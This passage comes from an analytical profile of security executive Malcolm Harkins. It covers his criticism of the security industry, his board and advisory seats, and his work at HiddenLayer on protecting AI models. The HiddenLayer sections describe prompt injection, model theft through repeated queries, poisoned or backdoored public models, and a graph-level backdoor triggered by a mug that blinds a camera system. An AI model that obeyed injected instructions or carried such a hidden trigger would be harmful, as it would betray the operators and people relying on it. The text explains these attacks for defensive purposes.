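*CISA's Evolving .gov Mission* came out on October 23. Three CSIS researchers, Jensen, Nair and Atalan, wrote it, so Harkins' own contribution is hard to identify. According to MeriTalk, the report recommended more than 20 changes, including dashboards that show agencies their risks, steadier staffing at CISA, and joint planning teams to work with the agencies. Federal News Network reported the researchers' view that money was not the main problem and that the government had to plan and coordinate better. At the launch, CISA's Eric Goldstein stressed that the agency could not do the job without funding from Congress. The two positions are compatible, since CyberScoop listed additional resources among the report's three main groups of recommendations.

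### Advising the industry he criticised

Harkins wrote the blog post *The Rise of the Cyber Industrial Complex* (BlackBerry, 2019) while at Cylance. In it, he said he had concluded almost ten years earlier that the security industry profits from the insecurity of computing, so the industry as a whole has no real economic incentive to solve the problem. *The Rise of the Cyber Industrial Complex and Expense in Depth* (Harkins, 2019), written for ICIT that July, developed the argument. Its title plays on "defence in depth", the practice of layering controls so that one catches what another misses. In "expense in depth", a company buys a second product because the first doesn't work properly.

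On Intel's podcast, Harkins described how a vendor with an established product cuts research to raise its profit margin, then spends heavily on marketing to persuade customers that the product is still good enough. He repeated a former Qualcomm chief information officer's advice that companies consider replacing their security products every couple of years.

Harkins has advised several start-ups. HiddenLayer (2023) named three of his board and advisory roles when it hired him, and The Org lists him, without dates, as an adviser to Cyvatar, SafeBreach and BlackCloak.

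| Organisation | Business | Harkins' role |
|---|---|---|
| CyberRisk Alliance | Security news and events | Board member by 2021, and still listed in 2026 |
| TrustMAPP | Software for measuring and planning security programmes | Board member from August 2019 |
| Cyvatar | Security services by subscription | Adviser |
| SafeBreach | Simulated attacks that test a company's controls | Adviser |
| BlackCloak | Protection for executives' private devices and accounts | Adviser |

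These seats are compatible with his criticism, which was aimed mainly at vendors living off old products. Someone who thinks the established products are bad has a reason to help build new ones, and SafeBreach sells a way to test whether a company's existing controls work. But directors have a duty to shareholders, as Harkins said on the podcast, and shareholders want sales. Each of these start-ups is also one more supplier for a company to pay. Harkins answers that customers should switch off controls that don't work before buying better ones, and should judge all of them by risk, total cost and friction. But the Cylance bypass showed that some duplication is worth paying for.

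When Harkins joined TrustMAPP's board, TrustMAPP quoted him praising its ability to show a company's security "from a maturity perspective" as an intelligent way to plan spending. Six years later, in his ReversingLabs interview, he dismissed maturity scores as a goal. A score can help with planning without being a sensible goal, but Harkins spoke much more favorably about maturity when he was promoting a product that measured it.

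His most interesting proposed remedy, which would apply to old and new vendors alike, was to review major breaches the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. He suggested it just after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. The reviewers would identify the controls that failed and publish the findings, including the names of the companies that sold them. This would help buyers, who struggle to tell good products from bad partly because breached companies seldom reveal which product let the attacker through.

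Harkins did not say on the podcast who would run the reviews or whether companies would have to cooperate. Assigning blame would also be difficult. At the FTC hearing, Nather cited an analysis of the Equifax breach, in which a scan for a known flaw checked only the top-level directory because someone had used the wrong settings. Naming the scanner's maker would have been unfair if the product worked when used properly, though a maker might deserve some blame for a tool so easy to misuse.

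Reviewing breaches alone would still not show which controls work, because companies that were not breached may have used the same products. Garin Pace of the insurer AIG told the same hearing that insurers need to know what companies looked like before something went wrong, and what companies that had no trouble looked like. Adding that comparison would make Harkins' proposal much stronger.

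## HiddenLayer: from adviser to chief security and trust officer

Three former Cylance employees, Chris Sestito, Jim Ballard and Tanner Burns, founded HiddenLayer in March 2022. In a letter signed by Harkins, HiddenLayer (2024) described its origins to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes widely used security standards. Sestito had led threat research at Cylance, and the three had been responsible for responding to the Skylight bypass in 2019. They saw the bypass as an early sign of attacks to come.

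Harkins told ReversingLabs that the founders wanted to do for models what endpoint detection and response does for computers. Many companies already used this software, which watches computers for suspicious behaviour and reacts to it. Harkins believes such a product for models would have let Cylance detect and stop the attack. This is only partly convincing, because Skylight's researchers worked on their own copy of the antivirus, so Cylance might have seen little of what they were doing. A monitor could have helped later by spotting padded files when someone tried to use them against a customer.

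Harkins also likes to point out that HiddenLayer launched months before ChatGPT, and says he can't think of another case where the protection came before the technology. But machine learning wasn't new, as he knew from Intel and Cylance.

Harkins says he advised HiddenLayer's founders from the start, while he was working at Epiphany. He also endorsed the company in the announcement of its first platform, reproduced in SourceSecurity's *HiddenLayer*, saying that its products "allow our Security Operations teams to stay ahead of the new threats in AI". The announcement gave only his Epiphany title, so readers would have taken him for an independent security chief, perhaps a customer, and not known that he was advising the company.

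HiddenLayer raised $50 million in September 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and announced Harkins' appointment on October 17. The job resembles the one he had at Cylance. He reports to chief executive Sestito, oversees internal security and compliance, works on law and public policy, and talks to security chiefs at other organisations about the risks of AI.

The letter to NIST, dated February 1, 2024, is an example of the policy work. It asked the agency to add to its standards requirements for "purpose built" tools, including tools that protect models while they are running. HiddenLayer sold such tools, so the requirements would have helped its sales whether or not they had merit.

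### What the company sells

Model scanning means checking a model file for tampering or hidden malicious code before anyone uses it. Developers often download models from public repositories, and some of the files are in risky formats such as Pickle, which stores Python data but can also carry instructions that run when a program opens the file. In December 2022 HiddenLayer's researchers showed that an attacker could use a model to deliver ransomware. According to the letter to NIST, they had since found thousands of public models with poisoned data, backdoors or malicious code, but the letter gives no separate count for each.

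Runtime protection means monitoring a model's inputs and outputs while it is in use, to detect and block attacks. One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions into the text a chatbot reads to override its operator's instructions. Another is sending the model many queries in order to copy it. Runtime protection software can raise an alert or give the attacker misleading answers.

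The company has since added two more products and renamed the originals:

| Purpose | First platform | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check model files before use | Model Scanner | Model Scanner | AI Supply Chain Security |
| Watch models in use | Machine Learning Detection & Response | Artificial Intelligence Detection & Response | AI Runtime Security |
| Attack models to find weaknesses | – | Automated Red Teaming | AI Attack Simulation |
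| Find the AI a company already has | – | – | AI Discovery |

Some attacks are hard to catch at either stage. Harkins described a colleague's method of hiding a backdoor in a model's computational graph, the sequence of calculations it carries out. A camera system with this backdoor could recognise people normally until one of them held up a mug, and then fail to detect that person. Harkins said ordinary controls would miss the backdoor. A runtime monitor might miss it too, since a person holding a mug doesn't look suspicious.

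The first version of HiddenLayer's monitor also used machine learning to assess activity, so an attacker could try to fool it much as Skylight fooled the antivirus. HiddenLayer's customers therefore have good reason to ask it the questions Harkins advises companies to ask every security vendor: where its models came from, how it checked them for tampering and what it would do in an incident.

### Why Harkins thinks models need their own controls

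Harkins begins by arguing that a company that gets a material benefit from a model faces a material risk if someone compromises that model. He says the company should either reduce the risk or disclose it to investors. The letter to NIST says only that such a risk "could occur".

The caution is justified. Intel's office computers surely provided a material benefit in 2010, yet by Harkins' account the McAfee update disabled thousands of them without causing material harm. The risk depends on how long a company can manage without the model and on whether anyone would notice if its answers were wrong, since a sabotaged model that keeps running may do more damage than one that stops.

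He then argues that ordinary security products were not built to protect models. In the letter, he compares AI with the moves from mainframes to personal computers, smartphones and the cloud, each of which made some existing controls inadequate. Models come in file types that ordinary scanners weren't designed to check. An attacker may not need special access, because anyone who is allowed to use a model can send it hostile queries.

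The letter's main evidence is Cylance, which met several security standards and had what Harkins calls a world-class security team. He wrote that "NONE" of its controls stopped the bypass. But Skylight studied the product outside Cylance's network, where the company's firewalls and access rules could not have stopped Skylight. The case shows that securing a company's own systems does not secure a product it ships. A bank that keeps a model on its own servers is better protected because it can limit who queries the model and how often.

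Harkins concludes that models need controls of their own, even on internal networks. He told ReversingLabs about a peer who was considering HiddenLayer's products but doubted that a model used only by staff needed them. Harkins asked whether the peer's company gave extra protection to sensitive databases and factory systems on its internal network, and it did. He then asked where the model had come from, and the peer said a public repository. Harkins said a company's systems might scan an e-mailed PDF half a dozen times before it opens, but this company was not scanning the model at all.

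This is his strongest argument, because a company would only have to treat a valuable model as it already treats other valuable systems. There is also some evidence that others share his concern. Mitchell (2026), in *Internal AI systems emerge as top breach risk*, reported on a survey of more than 1,800 security and IT leaders by ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring. In the survey, 55 percent said that AI agents, the infrastructure behind them and generative AI applications were now their biggest attack-surface risk, meaning the part of their systems most exposed to attackers. The survey measured how worried these leaders were and did not count attacks.

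### The matrix of 25 controls

To support the claim about ordinary products, Harkins drew up a matrix that compares about 25 common security controls with the known attacks on AI. ReversingLabs listed the attacks in three groups:

- attacks on the model itself, such as poisoning its training data, evading it or stealing it
- malicious input, such as prompt injection
- attacks through the supply chain, such as malware hidden in a model file

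Harkins colours a control red if it is not designed to deal with the attack, yellow if it gives indirect or partial protection, and green if it is designed for that purpose. He described the result, which had no green, as "a sea of red with a little bit of yellow".

One yellow example is the web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. Harkins accepts that some of these firewalls now catch simple prompt injections, but expects them to miss more skilful ones.

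Harkins defines the colours by what a control was designed for, so an older product can't be green however much it helps. That makes the lack of green less striking. ReversingLabs' article described green controls as sufficient for the risk, a different standard that would need testing, but Harkins appears to have assigned the colours by judgment. The matrix can still help a security chief find attacks that nobody has planned for.

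### Old and new defences together

In *Traditional Cybersecurity Controls DO NOT STOP Attacks Against AI*, an article for the RSA Conference, Harkins (2024) calls firewalls, encryption and access controls essential, despite the absolute-sounding title. He recommends combining them with defences made for AI, such as testing models with hostile inputs. The CERT Coordination Center gave similar advice after the Cylance bypass.

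Harkins was less careful when he told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the $300 billion spent on information security "does not protect AI models". The same report quoted Hillai Ben Sasson of Wiz, a cloud security company that had found a serious flaw affecting cloud services, as saying that "AI security is first and foremost infrastructure security." An attacker who takes over a server can steal or alter the model on it without sending a prompt, so some of the $300 billion does protect models by securing the servers they run on.

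TrustedSec, a security consultancy, goes further and argues that companies can extend their existing types of control to AI without reinventing any. Its advice is mainly for companies that use other people's AI, and a major concern for them is the data staff send to outside providers. Harkins' case is stronger for companies that build or host models.

Those companies may still not need a specialist supplier. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products, bought the model-protection start-up Robust Intelligence in August 2024, according to Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*. Palo Alto Networks, best known for firewalls, tells security chiefs in *Are Enterprises Securing the Wrong Layer of AI?* that traditional application testing is insufficient and that they must assess the model itself. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks also have products to sell, but their interest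 suggests that Harkins is right about the gap. If they fill it well, customers could avoid buying another product, as Harkins wanted when he criticised "expense in depth".

### How common are the attacks?

Many security chiefs tell Harkins that attacks on AI are a low priority because they rarely see any. He replies with a lesson he drew from Cylance, that nobody sees such attacks without a way to detect them. But a lack of monitoring doesn't show that attacks are happening. HiddenLayer has tried to fill the gap in evidence with annual surveys.

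The first is the source of the BetaNews headline *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024). HiddenLayer released the second in March 2025, though its dateline misprints the year as 2024. For that one, the company surveyed 250 IT leaders, whom Pearcy (2025), writing on the company's website, describes as responsible for securing or developing AI. The third (HiddenLayer, 2026) covered 250 IT and security leaders.

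| Finding | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely knew of an AI breach in the past year | 74% | Not in the announcement |
| Did not know whether they had had one | Not in the announcement | 31% |
| Traced AI breaches to malware from public repositories | 45% (models) | 35% (models and code) |
| Had withheld reports of a breach for fear of the reaction | 45% | 53% |
| Had internal disputes over who controls AI security | 76% | 73% |

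The 2025 announcement compares its 74 percent with 67 percent a year earlier, not 77. The 77 percent figure probably included people who were less sure. If 31 percent did not know in 2026, at most 69 percent could have known of a breach, a fall from 74 percent unless the question changed. The announcements also don't define a breach, so the term could cover anything from a stolen model to a chatbot that someone prompted to misbehave. The size of the latest sample is uncertain too, because HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page for the report, refers to more than 500 security professionals.

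The research firm Gartner (2025) asked 302 cybersecurity leaders a narrower question, and 32 percent said their organisations had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months. This figure can't be compared directly with HiddenLayer's, because it may include failed attacks and leaves out attacks that didn't use prompts. But it is better evidence that attacks are fairly common, because the question specified what counted as an attack.

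### Who should be responsible

HiddenLayer's figures on internal disputes barely changed between the two reports. Harkins and Matt Keating, head of AI security at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, wrote about the problem in *Putting an end to the AI cyber responsibility turf wars*, a CyberScoop commentary published during the Biden administration. Booz Allen's venture arm invests in HiddenLayer. Harkins and Keating complained that federal leaders expected industry to take the lead while industry waited for legislators, and that inside companies, security chiefs, technology chiefs and new chief AI officers were all unsure who was in charge.

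Keating and Harkins answered that everyone shares the responsibility. They said government should legislate, and could one day require an "AI bill of materials" modelled on the lists of components that some software suppliers already provide. They compared companies that develop models to builders, who must build to code, and said companies that put those models into their own products must then add the equivalent of fire alarms and evacuation routes.

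That divides the work between organisations but doesn't settle who decides within one. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 made a similar complaint at an event covered in Axios' *Clear AI governance frameworks are key to manage cyber risks, experts say* (2025). She called discussions of AI governance at many companies "woefully inadequate" and expected "a few hits" before they got it right.

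Harkins was blunter with ReversingLabs, saying that most sizeable companies had set up an AI committee but that the roles and accountability beneath it were "all mucked up". He suggested something like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for cybersecurity, under which companies would have to attest to the state of their controls for the technology they make and the technology they use. This is a better answer than shared responsibility, because someone would have to sign the attestation. Such a law would also force a company to look closely at its suppliers. Harkins tells companies to question even their lawyers, accountants and the firm that runs their lifts about how they use AI.

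### The case against banning chatbots

Many companies barred their staff from using ChatGPT after its release. Harkins thinks most of these bans were a mistake, because employees find a way round them and the security team can no longer see what they are doing. The result is shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without the company's knowledge or approval. He had seen departments at Intel do much the same with Wi-Fi. He accepts that a company sometimes has to block a tool, but only briefly and for a specific reason.

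He prefers what he calls his roundabout theory, which he first applied to social media. Cars keep moving through a roundabout, drivers pay attention, and collisions tend to be less serious. For chatbots, he would show employees a screen that tells them not to enter personal information or intellectual property and warns that the company will hold them accountable, possibly through discipline, if they do. A manager who wants help with a performance review might then ask how to coach an abrasive employee without naming the person. Harkins guesses that simple measures like this would remove about 95 percent of the risk.

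The comparison works better for the frequency of accidents than for their severity. A roundabout makes collisions milder by slowing the cars, but a warning doesn't limit the damage once someone has pasted in a trade secret. It also depends on employees reading it every time, and they may soon click through it without thinking. In Harkins' 9 Box of Controls, a warning that an employee must act on is closer to manual prevention than to the automated kind he favours. Software that detects confidential text before it leaves the company would be a useful addition.

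In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 76 percent called shadow AI a definite or probable problem, up from 61 percent a year earlier. That fits Harkins' account, but it doesn't show that bans are the cause. To show that, the survey would have to compare companies that banned chatbots with those that didn't.

### The record to late 2026

Harkins also promotes the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that develops standards for protecting AI. The RSA Conference lists him as a member of CoSAI's Project Governing Board. He told ReversingLabs that he expected more standards on model signing from the group. A developer signs a model cryptographically so that anyone who downloads it can check who published it and whether it has changed since. A signature does not show that the original was safe, so a company would still need to scan the file.

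On March 10, 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced that Harkins had joined the CSO Hall of Fame, which the trade publication CSO runs to honour security leaders. He was due to be formally recognised at CSO's conference in Nashville in May. Foundry, which organises the conference, listed him for three sessions on May 12. One was about planning for risks that change faster than a company can, now that AI systems help to build their successors. Another, "When Trust has No Security, AI Risks Everything", was about why a compliant, well-built AI system is not necessarily secure. He had made the same point about Cylance's certifications in his letter to NIST.

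On September 2, 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million funding round led by the investment firm Delta-v Capital. The round brought its total funding to more than $155 million, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. The company said its annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year and that it had signed more than 50 new platform customers. Sestito said revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M*.

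These figures are good evidence of demand, but they don't measure how many attacks the products stop. Cylance also had investors and a fast-growing customer base before Skylight tested its model. HiddenLayer plans to spend part of the new funding on protecting coding agents, AI systems that write, review and release software with much less human oversight than traditional development tools.
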